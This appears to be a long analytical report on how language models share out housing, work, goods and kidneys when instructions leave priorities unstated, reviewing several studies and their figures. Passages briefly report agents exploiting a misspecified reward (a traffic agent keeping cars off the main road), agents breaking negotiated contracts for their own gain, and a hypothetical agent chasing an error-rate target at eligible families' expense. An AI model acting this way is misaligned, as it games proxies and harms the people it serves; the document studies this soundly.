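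For a while, a state could even benefit from making more errors. States with an error rate of about 13.33% or more in 2025 or 2026 may delay the new charge, so a state at 13.2% faced a 15% share while one at 13.4% could put it off. That opportunity ended with the 2026 fiscal year. There is no evidence that any state aimed for a higher rate, but an agent told only to minimise the state's bill would have had a reason to.

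Human managers face the same penalties, so the problem exists without AI. FRAC says states are already asking for more verification and making households renew more often. But Axios reported in June that some of the extra recertification work is going to AI systems. A caseworker may feel uneasy when an eligible family gives up, but an agent whose objective is the error rate has no such check unless somebody adds one.

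### A fixed order when supply shrinks

A rule can cover every case and still have a gap, because its writer had a particular amount of the resource in mind. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) study what happens to two kinds of priority rule as the resource runs short. With a fixed order, everyone in the first category gets the resource before anyone in the second. If it runs out partway through a category, the people in that category have equal chances, and those below get nothing. With weighted shares, each category gets a set proportion of the supply, however much there is.

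A rule for dividing homes between categories of household also affects other groups when the categories contain different mixes of people. Suppose 100 families and 100 single adults need homes. Group X, perhaps people from one part of the city, consists of 90 of the families and 10 of the single adults. Group Y consists of the other 10 families and 90 single adults. The rule doesn't mention either group. It is either "families first" or "70% of homes to families and 30% to single adults", with any homes left over from one category going to the other.

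| Homes available | Families first: X housed | Families first: Y housed | 70/30 shares: X housed | 70/30 shares: Y housed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 95% | 55% | 95% | 55% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% | 66% | 34% |
| 50 | 45% | 5% | 33% | 17% |
| 10 | 9% | 1% | 6.6% | 3.4% |

With 150 homes, the two rules give identical results, and an official might choose "families first" because it is simpler. With 100 homes, that rule excludes all single adults, and X's chance of a home rises from 1.7 times Y's to nine times Y's. An agent that kept applying the rule would be following its instructions exactly, although the official who wrote them may never have meant to exclude anyone.

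The way officials measure the disparity can hide this. With 10 homes instead of 100, the gap between X and Y under "families first" shrinks from 80 percentage points to 8, but members of X are still nine times as likely as members of Y to get a home. Moon and Guha argue that officials tend to look at the difference in percentage points, while people waiting for housing are more likely to notice how their chances compare with other people's.

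Moon and Guha apply their model to Toronto's shelter population in October 2024. The categories are families and single adults, and the groups are refugee claimants and everyone else. If the city housed 5% of the shelter population, or 468 people, and put families first, 5.5% of refugee claimants would get housing, compared with 4.4% of everyone else. The gap is only about one percentage point, but it makes a refugee claimant's chance of getting housing 26% higher. With weights of 70% for families and 30% for single adults, the relative difference falls to 13%.

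Moon and Guha describe the disparities under a fixed order as potentially "explosive", but their own example does not really show this. Once there are too few homes even for the families, the ratio between the groups stops changing, at a modest 1.26 in Toronto. The ratio becomes extreme only if a group barely appears in the top category, as Y does in the table. The model also covers only one round of allocation and leaves out staff discretion, and Moon and Guha chose the 70/30 weights arbitrarily.

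Weighted shares are not necessarily fairer than "families first". They house some single adults while families are still in a shelter, which is wrong if families are worse off and the aim is priority to the worst off. The two rules also have different effects when more people apply. If ten more families joined the list when there were 150 homes, "families first" would cut a single adult's chance of a home from 50% to 40% without changing the families' chances. With 100 homes and fixed 70/30 shares, the same ten families would lower only the families' chances, from 70% to 64%. An authority that wrote down an order of priority without considering how many homes or applicants there might be has probably not decided which of these rules it wants.

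### Would fuller instructions close the gaps?

A manager could close many gaps with an hour's work. They can name the period over which shares should be equal, say that ties go to a lottery, and add that "families first" applies only while there are at least 120 homes. Public bodies have written down harder things, such as NICE's severity weights, so an agency has little excuse for leaving these gaps open because nobody got round to them.

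More detail does not help if it describes the wrong target. Congress put a definition of the payment error rate into the U.S. Code, and federal reviewers apply it to the dollar. An agent given the full definition would know precisely what to pursue, but the definition leaves out wrongful refusals. Such a mistake may do more harm when the agent is more capable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recounts a 2022 study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, which found that more capable agents often exploit a badly specified reward more thoroughly, scoring higher on the proxy and lower on the real goal. In one of the study's traffic simulations, which rewarded average speed instead of short journeys, an agent learned to keep cars from joining the main road. Those systems learned by trial and error from a numerical reward. A language model agent reading prose might notice that its instruction makes no sense,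 but it might equally write an optimiser with the same flaw.

The evidence so far suggests that agents may be poor at drafting the clauses missing from their instructions. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested language model agents that negotiated contracts in ordinary prose and then carried them out. The agents could have written terms for what should happen if circumstances changed, but they failed to do so, and their contracts were worth less than those of a simple bargaining rule. They also broke contracts when it suited them. Because these agents were bargaining for their own side, the result raises doubts about their foresight but doesn't measure how well they would help an official write a policy.

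Some gaps exist because the people in charge disagree. A transit board may unanimously pass a motion to "balance ridership and coverage" because members who want opposite things can all vote for it, but the board would split if the motion included a percentage. The manager who writes the agent's instructions could easily add "60/40", but would then be making a decision the board had avoided.

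## What priorities do language models show when they share out work, goods and housing?

If a board never votes on 60/40 and the manager leaves it out of the instructions, the agent still has to put somebody first. A model's default priority is the order of preference among recipients that it shows when its instructions do not set one. Researchers have had models assign work, divide goods and money, and rank homeless households, and have found no default priority that holds across these tasks. The same model can favour the largest total when it has to work out an allocation and equal shares when it picks one from a list. The evidence comes entirely from simulations, invented cases and past records, so no model's answer affected what anyone received.

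### A mayor with work to hand out

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models each play the mayor of a small town and assign tasks to its 12 residents. The residents were smaller language models, and the tasks were maths problems and research questions with known answers. A resident's only income was a commission for each task, paid whether or not the answer was right. The researchers ran 63 simulations of 50 tasks each. Because the mayor could reassign a task after a wrong answer, a simulation lasted about 100 rounds.

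The mayor's instructions were to allocate work "fairly and efficiently" and to consider the residents' capabilities, their performance and the overall distribution of tasks. The instructions gave no weights, so the mayor had to decide how to balance fairness and efficiency. After each round the mayor saw every resident's record, the total returns so far and the Gini coefficient. Returns are correct answers divided by the cost of the computing that produced them, so a resident who is usually right can produce higher returns than one who is always right but costs more to run.

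Shi and colleagues measure equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each resident got. With 12 residents, equality is 0.25 if three share all the work equally and 0.5 if six do. They multiply equality by returns to get a combined score. They also ran simple rules for comparison. The efficiency rule chooses from the residents with the best returns so far, and the fairness rule chooses whoever has had the fewest tasks.

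| Allocator | Equality | Returns | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness rule | 0.96 | 39 | 36.5 |
| Efficiency rule | 0.25 | 122 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best-scoring model) | 0.59 | 54 | 30.1 |
| Kimi-K2 (most equal model) | 0.64 | 48 | 28.5 |
| HunYuan-TurboS (model with the highest returns) | 0.45 | 69 | 28.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 34 | 27.6 |
| Grok 4 (model with the lowest returns) | 0.62 | 35 | 22.2 |
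| GPT-5-High (least equal and lowest-scoring model) | 0.42 | 44 | 18.0 |

All 20 models shared the work less equally than random choice did and earned higher returns. This matches the direction of Shi and colleagues' conclusion that most of the models are strongly utilitarian by default, pursuing the largest total even when this causes severe inequality. But a utilitarian allocator would have earned far more. Random choice scored 0.82 for equality and earned returns of 34, while the efficiency rule scored 0.25 and earned 122. The models gave up between 32% and 71% of the difference in equality and gained between 1% and 40% of the difference in returns.

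GPT-5-High concentrated the work about as much as if five residents had shared it all, yet its returns were only 14% higher than the fairness rule's. Grok 4 did worse than the fairness rule on both measures. An allocator that tossed a coin before each task to choose between the two rules might have beaten even the best-scoring model, DeepSeek-V3-0324. If both rules get the same proportion of answers right, this allocator would reach an equality of about 0.6 and returns of about 59, slightly ahead of DeepSeek-V3-0324 on both. This rough estimate suggests that the models were well inside the efficiency-equity frontier, so some of the inequality they produced could have been avoided without lowering returns.

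One cause seems to be that several models relied too much on the standard test scores listed for each resident in the opening prompt. These scores turned out to predict returns poorly. Grok 4's assignments had a correlation of 0.88 with the scores but only 0.26 with the returns residents went on to earn. For DeepSeek-V3-0324, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.76.

The prompt itself may have encouraged this. The version printed in the paper is worded as if it includes each resident's cost, but it lists only test scores, so the mayor has to learn the costs from the running record. It also contains a short example in which the mayor gives a task to Mark, who fails, and then to John Doe, who succeeds and gets the next task too. A model that followed the example closely would keep rewarding whoever had done well, so it would be unfair to call that behavior the model's own default.

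### The combined score is also a value judgement

Both the fairness rule and the efficiency rule outscored every model, and random choice outscored 15 of the 20. These results don't by themselves show that the models are bad at balancing the two goals, because the score builds in a particular view of the right balance. It multiplies equality by returns, so an allocator who halves equality keeps the same score if returns double. The researchers chose this trade-off and argue that it prevents an allocator from scoring well by sacrificing one goal completely, but the efficiency rule, which leaves most residents with little or no work, comes second in the table.

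Other ways of weighting equality against efficiency are just as reasonable and change which model ranks first. If the score used the square root of equality, so that inequality mattered less, the efficiency rule would get about 61 and the fairness rule 38, and Claude Sonnet 4 would be the top model. If the score squared equality, the fairness rule would get 36 and the efficiency rule 8. Kimi-K2 would then be the top model, but random choice would score higher than all 20 models.

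These figures use each allocator's average equality and average returns. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.49 on equality and 68.9 on returns, which multiply to 33.8, a higher score than the efficiency rule's. Its published score is 28.0, presumably because the researchers scored each simulation separately and then averaged the scores. Small differences in rank therefore mean very little, since the method of averaging can move a model past a benchmark.

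GPT-5-High does poorly under almost any formula because it had the lowest equality of all the models and the second-lowest returns. Yet it ranked second on a popular chat leaderboard, so an agency can learn little from a model's general reputation about how the model will allocate resources.

The simulation also tests only one kind of equity, equal shares of work. The residents have no needs, and none starts out worse off than the others, so the results cannot show whether a model would give priority to a villager without a bus.

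### Threats, rewards and shorter answers

Shi and colleagues then added text to the prompt for ten of the models. Promising a reward for an equal distribution and threatening a penalty for high inequality each raised equality by 0.08 on average, about as much as adding one more resident to the group that shares the work. Returns fell by 7.3 points with rewards and 6.3 with threats. Arguing that fairness is the accepted norm, or that it is valuable in itself, had less than half the effect on equality. Claude Sonnet 4 responded most strongly to threats: its equality rose by 0.23 and its returns fell by about 18 points.

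The researchers treat this as a vulnerability. It can also be read as obedience, since a penalty for inequality gives the mayor information about the principal's priorities that the original prompt left out. A public body would want its agent to respond to such information. It would be more worrying if a sentence in an applicant's letter had the same effect, but the study did not test this.

Another variation limited how much the mayor could write before choosing a resident. When explanations were cut to a single sentence, inequality rose for nearly all of the nine models tested, but returns fell for four of them. Shi and colleagues report that models became more utilitarian when they reasoned less, with equality falling and returns rising, but these results, from their appendix, support only the fall in equality. HunYuan-TurboS, which had been the most efficient model, did worse on both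 goals, as its returns dropped from 69 to 47 and its Gini coefficient rose from 0.55 to 0.74. Agencies pay for every word a model generates, so they have a reason to keep its reasoning short.

### A fair division, or just a division

The mayor had to learn what each resident could do, but in a simpler test the model is given the exact value each person places on each good. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example with two people and three goods. The first person values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. The allocator may leave a good unused.

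| Allocation | First person's benefit | Second person's benefit | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First good to the first person, second good to the second | 45 | 40 | Neither would rather have the other's share |
| Third good to the first person, first good to the second | 35 | 35 | Equal benefit |
| First good to the first person, the others to the second | 45 | 65 | Highest minimum |
| Second good to the second person, the others to the first | 80 | 40 | Largest total |

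Hosseini and Khanna gave four models ten allocation problems that researchers had put to human volunteers in 2007, and asked each model 100 times for the fairest allocation. People chose the most equal outcome in 30.7% of their answers, while the models chose it in only 6.5% to 8.5%. The models chose the largest total more often than people did, in 17% to 36% of answers compared with 12%. They also often chose envy-free allocations, in which nobody prefers someone else's share.

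The models favoured the largest total more strongly when the prompt did not mention fairness. When "fair" was replaced with "most desirable", or the prompt asked simply for "an allocation", every model's most common answer became the allocation with the largest total in the three problems where only one allocation achieved it. Asking for something "acceptable by all" also pushed the models towards the total. These results are the most direct evidence of a utilitarian default in any of these studies, and they are relevant to the dial-a-ride manager who writes only "schedule the vans".

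Equal outcomes may have been rare partly because they are harder to find. In their explanations, the models hand out goods one at a time, each to somebody who values it highly. This tends to produce a large total benefit but rarely equal benefits. In one problem, three people shared three goods and 5 units of money. One way of giving each person a good produced benefits of 45, 40 and 45, and giving the money to the second person then raised all three to 45. More than half of the human volunteers found this solution. GPT-4o found it in 8% of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never did.

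When the researchers listed the possible allocations and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o picked the exactly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70% of the time in four of the five. Both models therefore seem to have treated equality as fair, but they could not reliably construct an equal allocation themselves. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose the equal allocation, which looks more like a preference than a failure to work out an equal split.

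Telling a model what to aim for did not close the gap either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 85% to 100% of its answers when told to maximise the total benefit, but when models were told to make benefits equal, GPT-4o succeeded in only about 17% of its answers across four problems, and the other models did much worse.

The low success rates are probably out of date. All four models date from 2024, newer ones are much better at this kind of arithmetic, and a current agent could write a small optimiser that finds the equal allocation every time. There is less reason to think that better arithmetic has changed what a model does when nobody mentions fairness.

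### Ranking homeless households

Real allocation decisions rarely come with exact values for everyone. *Street-Level AI*, by Pokharel and colleagues, tested models on homelessness services in St. Louis. The first part of the study used ten pairs of households from an earlier experiment with human volunteers. For each pair, a model had to give one household transitional housing and the other emergency shelter. The prompt mentioned household need and the scarcity of transitional housing but did not specify whether to favour the household at greater risk or the one likely to do better.

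Eight models chose between the households in each pair ten times under four conditions. Given only facts such as income, disability and number of children, they usually chose the same household each time a pair was repeated, but it was the higher-risk household in some pairs and the lower-risk one in others. Given only forecasts of each household's risk of returning to homelessness, every model except GPT-3.5 consistently favoured the lower-risk household, while GPT-3.5 chose the higher-risk one 94% of the time. Given both facts and forecasts, nearly every model moved towards the choice it had made from forecasts alone. Asking a model to make its own forecast first had little effect.

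If an agency that must put vulnerable households first added a risk forecast to the file, perhaps to help identify them, it could therefore cause most of these models to pass them over. Stating the policy in the prompt might well prevent this, but the researchers did not test that. GPT-4 at first declined to choose, saying it was not qualified, and the researchers repeated the prompt until it answered. That refusal is relevant to how agents should behave when instructions are incomplete.

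In the second part, two models ranked real households assessed between 2021 and 2024: 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. A model compared two households at a time, for about 40% of all possible pairs, and the researchers combined the results into a full ranking. They did this twice with each model.

If a model applied any stable priority, its two rankings should have been nearly the same. The table shows how closely the two rankings matched, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

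| Households | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Each run used a different random selection of pairs, but that can hardly explain such low figures. Each single adult appeared in about 130 comparisons per run, which should be enough to rank someone the model judged consistently. The reasons behind the rankings also changed. In one Llama run for single adults, living in a car affected the ranking in one direction, and in the next run it had a slight effect in the other. Unanswered questions also affected a household's ranking.

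This kind of inconsistency is worse than a deliberate lottery like the one in New York's ventilator guidelines. When a model's ranking changes from run to run, a household's place also depends partly on chance, but nobody can tell what the odds are, and the output looks like a considered judgement.

The models' rankings had almost no relationship to the official scores. Correlations with the VI-SPDAT questionnaire and a second local score, which measures medical frailty, ranged from −0.20 to 0.22. These low correlations count less against the models because the official scores themselves match caseworkers' decisions poorly. When one family got intensive housing help and another did not, the VI-SPDAT ranked the family that got help higher 53% of the time, barely better than chance, and the models did so 51% to 54% of the time. For single adults, the figure was 69% for the VI-SPDAT, compared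 with about 62% for Llama and 52% for DeepSeek.

The two ranking models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers chose them because the records were confidential and had to stay on their own computers. An agency with the same constraint could now run far stronger models locally, and these might well be more consistent. The agency could easily check this by having a model rank the same list twice and comparing the results.

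### Small changes in how the question is put

A model that answers an allocation problem consistently may still change its answer when the wording, order or required format changes. Hosseini and Khanna normally let a model answer freely and then asked it to restate its allocation in a format that software could read. When they asked for that format from the start, the most common answer changed in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o, five for Llama, six for Gemini and seven for Claude. In one problem, Gemini gave the same allocation 99 times out of 100, but only 7 times out of 100 after the goods were listed in another order. People's needs and the available goods were the same in every version. Agents usually have to pass their results to other software, so a routine change to the output format could change who gets what.

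*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) found similar effects in requests for help with medical bills, rent and education. Lukk wrote 75 appeals modelled on real GoFundMe campaigns and varied the names to suggest the claimant's race and gender. Fourteen models then rated appeals one at a time, ranked small groups of them or divided $10,000 among a group. The models favoured claimants from ethnic minorities when rating appeals one at a time, but disadvantaged some of the same groups when ranking appeals side by side. An agency that tested its agent with ratings and then used it to rank people could get the direction of the bias wrong.

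The racial disparity was small in every format, but it was larger when the test was less obvious. When the appeals in a group differed only in the names, the models overwhelmingly split the money equally, and the disparity was $36. When the appeals also described different circumstances, as real ones do, the disparity was $121. Equal splits in an obvious test are therefore weak evidence that a model will treat groups equally in ordinary work.

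The reason for a claimant's hardship affected the models' decisions roughly ten times as much as race or gender. In one set of appeals, a tenant needs rent money after being laid off, after quitting to look for better work, or after being fired for missing shifts because of drinking. Models gave more to people whose troubles had an outside cause, as members of the public tend to do. The pattern held across models and formats, so it may be the most stable default priority found so far. Unlike fairness based on equal shares, need or priority to the worst off, it depends on blame. A housing service that ranks people by need should probably instruct its agent not to move a tenant down the list for losing a job through drinking.

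*Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a study of whether models contradict themselves on moral questions, includes a case about dividing a library system's funds. In one answer, the model defends equal access because it promotes social justice. In another, it concedes that funding the busiest branches could be morally justifiable from a utilitarian perspective. The answers don't strictly contradict each other, but a library manager who saw only one would be misled about the model's view.

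Models also differ from one another on the same question. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide social budgets for Spain and Germany. In the Spanish budget, Claude gave each category of pension spending an average of 5.1%, while GPT-4o gave 1.8%. Compared with actual spending, all four moved money towards subjects prominent in public debate, such as housing and employment. If models pick up their priorities from what people write about, groups that attract little attention may do badly by default.

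Language models do not always default to utilitarian choices. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that 11 models tended to prefer equal distribution over maximizing benefit for patients in medical dilemmas.

### Stricter standards than people apply

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-Terra, which appears to be the most recent model in any of these studies, along with several older ones. Each model played one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure. It was told what every item was worth to it and which items it would get, and then said whether its share was acceptable or whether it wanted to swap with another pirate. The study compared the models' answers with those of 150 people who faced the same questions. Because the models only judged their own share of somebody else's allocation, the study does not test them as allocators, and there seems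 to be no published test yet of the strongest models of late 2026 in that role.

Models and people ranked the standards of fairness in the same order, with envy-free shares at the top, but most models had a higher threshold for accepting a share. Han and colleagues looked at pirates' shares of a treasure that met one of three standards, the strictest of which requires a share to be worth at least a quarter of the treasure to the pirate who gets it. When people could see what everyone else had, they accepted 86% of these shares, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19%. The more advanced models were no closer to human judgement than the smaller ones. GPT-5.6-Terra matched the human answer 61% of the time, while Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, matched it 67% of the time.

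The models were also more likely than people to make swaps that brought a gain without leaving either pirate worse off. Every model made these swaps more than 80% of the time, compared with less than half for people. But most models never made a swap that helped another pirate and left themselves worse off, which a substantial share of the human participants did.

These results apply most directly to an agent that negotiates for an applicant, which might reject an offer the applicant would have been glad to take. The results are weaker evidence about an agent that allocates on behalf of a public body, since it has no share of its own to defend. If a strict dislike of envy carried over to that agent, it would be a poor guide to allocating scarce, indivisible goods. An authority with 12 homes and 40 applicants can avoid envy only by leaving every home empty, because applicants without a home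 will envy those who got one.

The standard a model applied also depended on what it was asked to decide. Han and colleagues had another model classify the written reasoning of three of the models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the three mostly compared it with a quarter of the treasure or with what the others had, but when asked whether to swap, they mostly considered their own gain. They recognised an envy-free allocation as such in either case, however. The researchers recommend that designers choose the question deliberately and have the model report which criterion it used.

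One remedy is to train a model on human judgements. Han and colleagues tried this with Phi-4 and Gemma 3, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Phi-4 improved on some questions, but mainly by learning to give the most common human answer, whatever the allocation. Gemma's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40%. The researchers blame the small amount of data and do not conclude that training cannot work. But few public bodies have large sets of carefully recorded judgements. An agent trained on a few thousand housing decisions might learn the usual decision and miss the exceptions, including those where a St. Louis caseworker gave the place to a less vulnerable household because it had more to gain.

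### When equity is part of the task

Most of the prompts so far left the priority open or named fairness without specifying how much it should count. In *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity*, Jadhav and More (2026) gave a model a clearer goal, which was to reduce inequality in energy costs without raising the total cost. The model set the rules of a simulated electricity market in Budapest, where households with solar panels and batteries could trade with their neighbours. Every six hours it chose a maximum and minimum price, a subsidy for low-income households and a carbon allowance.

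The researchers measured each household's energy burden, the share of its income spent on energy, and compared the model with a hand-written rule and with no policy.

| Policy | Gini coefficient of energy burden | Average energy burden | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.351 | 24.7% | €148 |
| Hand-written rule | 0.330 | 21.7% | €136 |
| Language model | 0.305 | 17.7% | €120 |

The model pursued equity when the task included it. The evidence that it reduced inequality compared with no policy is fairly solid, but its advantage over the rule could have been due to chance, since there were only five runs. A model with only 0.8 billion parameters achieved 92% of the largest model's reduction in inequality, which suggests the task needed very little reasoning once the model had a stated goal.

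However, the simulation let the model reduce inequality without giving anything up. Jadhav and More applied the subsidy as a discount that nobody had to pay for, so a more generous subsidy reduced both inequality and recorded costs. Differences in the subsidy's generosity account for 98.5% of the variation in inequality across the policies they tested. If other households had to fund the discount, the model would have to decide how much to take from them, which the instruction to reduce inequality does not specify. Jadhav and More say the most important next step is to repeat the experiment with a subsidy that somebody pays for.

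## What priorities do language models show when they ration health care?

In health care, helping one patient usually leaves another worse off. A kidney that goes to one patient, for example, leaves another on dialysis. When language models faced such decisions in one study, they almost never chose to flip a coin between two patients, but in another study, by some of the same researchers, they usually did. The most likely explanation is that the studies gave the models different information about the patients. Models tended to pick a patient when the two differed in age, health or expected benefit, and to prefer a lottery when the only difference was past behaviour. The models made all these choices in tests that did not affect anyone's care.

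### Two patients and one kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had nine models from 2024 and 2025 choose repeatedly between two patients who needed the same kidney. The cases came from earlier experiments with human volunteers, so the researchers could compare the models' choices with people's. In the first set of 14 pairs, the patients differed in age, drinking before diagnosis, number of dependent children, or several of these.

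Models and people mostly agreed when the patients differed only in age or drinking, favouring the younger patient and the lighter drinker. There was more disagreement about dependent children. Between a 32-year-old with two children and an 18-year-old with none, GPT-4o chose the 18-year-old every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the parent 97% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to favour patients with fewer children, but this may be partly an effect of the order in which the patients were described. In the pairs where nothing else differed, the patient with fewer children always came first, and reversing the order changed the model's choice in five of the 14 pairs.

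A second set tested how the models ranked one consideration against another. Its eight patient profiles varied by age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (good, or a skin cancer in remission). The 289 human volunteers tended to put age first but made exceptions, for example when the younger patient drank heavily and had had cancer. Some models applied one rule without exception. Two DeepSeek models consistently chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. These rules were not always stable. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age when they could see their earlier answers, but reversed the order when they could not.

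The models differed most from people in cases that earlier research had found divisive. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours they could work afterwards, and less to obesity and to time on the waiting list, which the American kidney rules reward. On this evidence, the models leaned towards efficiency, at least when the prompt included a number for the expected benefit.

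The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. In the first set, about 17% of human answers went against the majority's choice, while eight of the models departed from their own usual choice in only 0.2% to 6.2% of answers. This uniformity means that patients in the same position get the same answer, which is an advantage. But if a hospital used one such model for a hundred similar cases, the same kind of patient would lose almost every time, even where a large minority of people would have chosen otherwise.

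### Training a model on people's choices

Dickerson and colleagues then tried to teach models to choose as people do. They collected 40 decisions from each of 132 volunteers, trained four open models on 30 of each person's decisions and tested them on the other ten. The models predicted the choice between two patients 54% to 58% of the time before training, hardly better than guessing, and 69% to 77% of the time afterwards.

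This is a substantial gain from 3,960 examples, and a better result than Han and colleagues got from similar training on dividing treasure. However, a simple decision tree that used at most four questions about the patients reached 78% on the same test. An agency that wanted to imitate past decisions could use the tree, and its staff could read the tree's rule.

Training worked less well at reproducing the volunteers' hesitation. When the volunteers could also flip a coin instead of choosing, the best model's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. None of the models had flipped a coin before training. Afterwards they did so often, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

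Putting examples in the prompt helped even less. The researchers showed eight models 20 decisions by one person and asked them to predict that person's next 20. The models were right 51% to 64% of the time, which was not consistently better than without examples. A decision tree fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 77% of the time, so the examples contained a usable pattern. Newer models may be better at finding it, but an agency should not assume that pasting a few old case files into an agent's instructions will pass on the agency's priorities.

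### Responsible, but not last in line

People disagree about whether patients who helped cause their own illness should wait behind those who did not. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) put this question to 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. In each case, Patient B had a harmful habit, such as smoking, heavy drinking or drug use, and Patient A had none.

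Models and people gave Patient B almost the same average rating for responsibility for the habit, 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. In a second set of cases, about who should get the kidney, Patient B had given up the habit, and the doctor expected both patients to have the same chance of recovery and the same life expectancy. In the original human study, 67.6% chose Patient A, 3.2% chose Patient B and the rest preferred a random choice. The models preferred a random choice in 82.6% of trials. They also rated deciding on the basis of the habit as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9.

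Models differed widely around that average of four random choices in five. Most configurations chose randomly in nearly every trial, but Llama 4 Scout never did and almost always picked Patient A. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern, except that it gave the kidney to Patient B about 20% of the time. A hospital that switched to another supplier's model could therefore change how it treats blame when allocating kidneys.

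The models did give some weight to responsibility. They chose Patient A in 24.2% of trials when the patients had known that the habit was dangerous, but in only 7.5% when the patients had had no easy way of finding out. People's judgements barely changed with what the patients had known. An agent with this tendency would be more lenient towards patients from places where health information is hard to get. Some officials would welcome that as a correction for disadvantage, and others would say that only present need should count.

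Hosseini and colleagues see the lotteries as a stable commitment to fair procedure that grows stronger as models reason more. The claim of a commitment to fairness has reasonable support. In a separate run, they examined the written reasoning of five configurations. Of the 279 answers that rated the patient highly responsible and still randomised, 97% acknowledged the responsibility and gave fairness as the reason for setting it aside. But their keyword classifier was coarse, and a written reason may not be what produced the choice. The claim that reasoning strengthens the commitment has weaker support. Turning reasoning on raised the share of random choices from 81.5% to 88.0%, and two of the seven models account for most of the rise.

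It isn't obvious that the models should change to match the human majority. The American kidney points system awards no points for good past conduct, so an agent that ignored former smoking would be closer to official policy than one that copied the majority. Hosseini and colleagues say they endorse neither position.

Blame did count against claimants in Lukk's study of appeals for financial help, perhaps because giving somebody less money is easier to justify than refusing them a kidney. A housing office that had tested a model only on transplant decisions would not have discovered that blame could count against its applicants.

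### Why the coin flips disagree

Dickerson and colleagues had also offered their models a coin flip, on the same 14 pairs of patients, and the models rarely took it. People used it considerably more often. In the later study it was the models that favoured chance and people who did not. The two experiments look alike but differ in several respects:

| | Dickerson and colleagues | Hosseini and colleagues |
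|---|---|---|
| Differences between the patients | Age, drinking, dependent children, or several of these | One past harmful habit |
| Prospects after a transplant | No comparison given | The same for both patients |
| Random option | "Flip a coin", listed between the patients | "Decide Randomly", listed last |
| Other questions in the conversation | None | Responsibility, fault and unfairness |
| Models | Nine, from 2024 and 2025 | Twelve, mostly from 2025 and 2026 |

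The random option's label explains little of why models choose it. Hosseini and colleagues repeated their test on five models, varying the label. The models took the option in 79.3% of trials when it was called "decide randomly", 73.5% when it was called "flip a coin", and 59.1% when it was called "decline to choose". In the earlier study, models had also mostly passed over alternatives such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information".

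The later paper's explanation is that models choose readily when patients differ in ways commonly accepted as relevant, such as age or health, and randomise when only blame separates them. This is probably right but does not cover every case. Three of the earlier 14 pairs differed only in how much the patients drank, and the models seldom flipped a coin for those either. A model could have treated heavier drinking as a sign that the new kidney would fail sooner. The doctor's forecast in the later study ruled out that inference. Deleting the forecast and rerunning the cases would show how much it matters.

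The models' answers also depended on the rest of the conversation. When Hosseini and colleagues asked each question separately, with no earlier cases or answers in view, the share of random choices fell from 83% to 64%. Their main finding survives, as they say, but a drop of 19 percentage points is large. In the earlier study, removing the conversation had a small effect in the opposite direction. Without it, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped a coin for two of the pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 did so for one.

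One guess that fits both results is that a model becomes more likely to choose, or to randomise, the more it has already done so in the conversation. If so, an agent that works through 40 applications in one session might treat the last ones differently than it would have treated them alone. An agency can check this by running the same applications in separate sessions.

The models may also have changed. Only Llama 3.3 appears in both studies, and in the relabelling test its answers depended more on the label of the random option than the other models' answers did. Nobody seems to have run the newer models on the original prompts, so the published results cannot fully separate the effect of changing the models from the effect of changing the cases.

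### Does "justice" mean equal shares?

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* covers a wider range of medical decisions. GPT-4.1 drafted the cases from databases of rare diseases. Automated screening, followed by a check by six reviewers with medical or biomedical backgrounds, left 208 cases. Each ends in a choice between two medically defensible options that serve different principles: respecting the patient's wishes, helping the patient, avoiding harm, or justice. Eleven models answered with only a single letter.

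Every model ranked justice first, choosing the option that served it in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was available. The researchers divided justice into four kinds: priority for the greatest need, help for people who face barriers to care, equal distribution, and the greatest overall benefit. When the models chose justice, they most often chose equal distribution, and the paper concludes that models prefer it to distribution by need.

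This is hard to accept because the researchers defined equal distribution by asking whether very expensive treatments, such as one costing $2 million a year, are justifiable when they take a disproportionate share of a limited budget. Somebody who cared only about efficiency would ask the same thing. Suppose the $2 million would give one patient five healthy years, but could pay for 80 healthy years elsewhere at $25,000 each. A model that refuses the treatment might be protecting equal shares or maximising total healthy years, and it would return the same single letter in either case.

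The reported contests also set justice against the patient's wishes or benefit, rather than equal shares against need. They therefore cannot show what a model would do with two patients, one of them sicker, and enough medicine to treat one fully or both partially. No people answered the same 208 cases, so it is unknown whether doctors or the public would have chosen justice less often.

### Who is making the decision?

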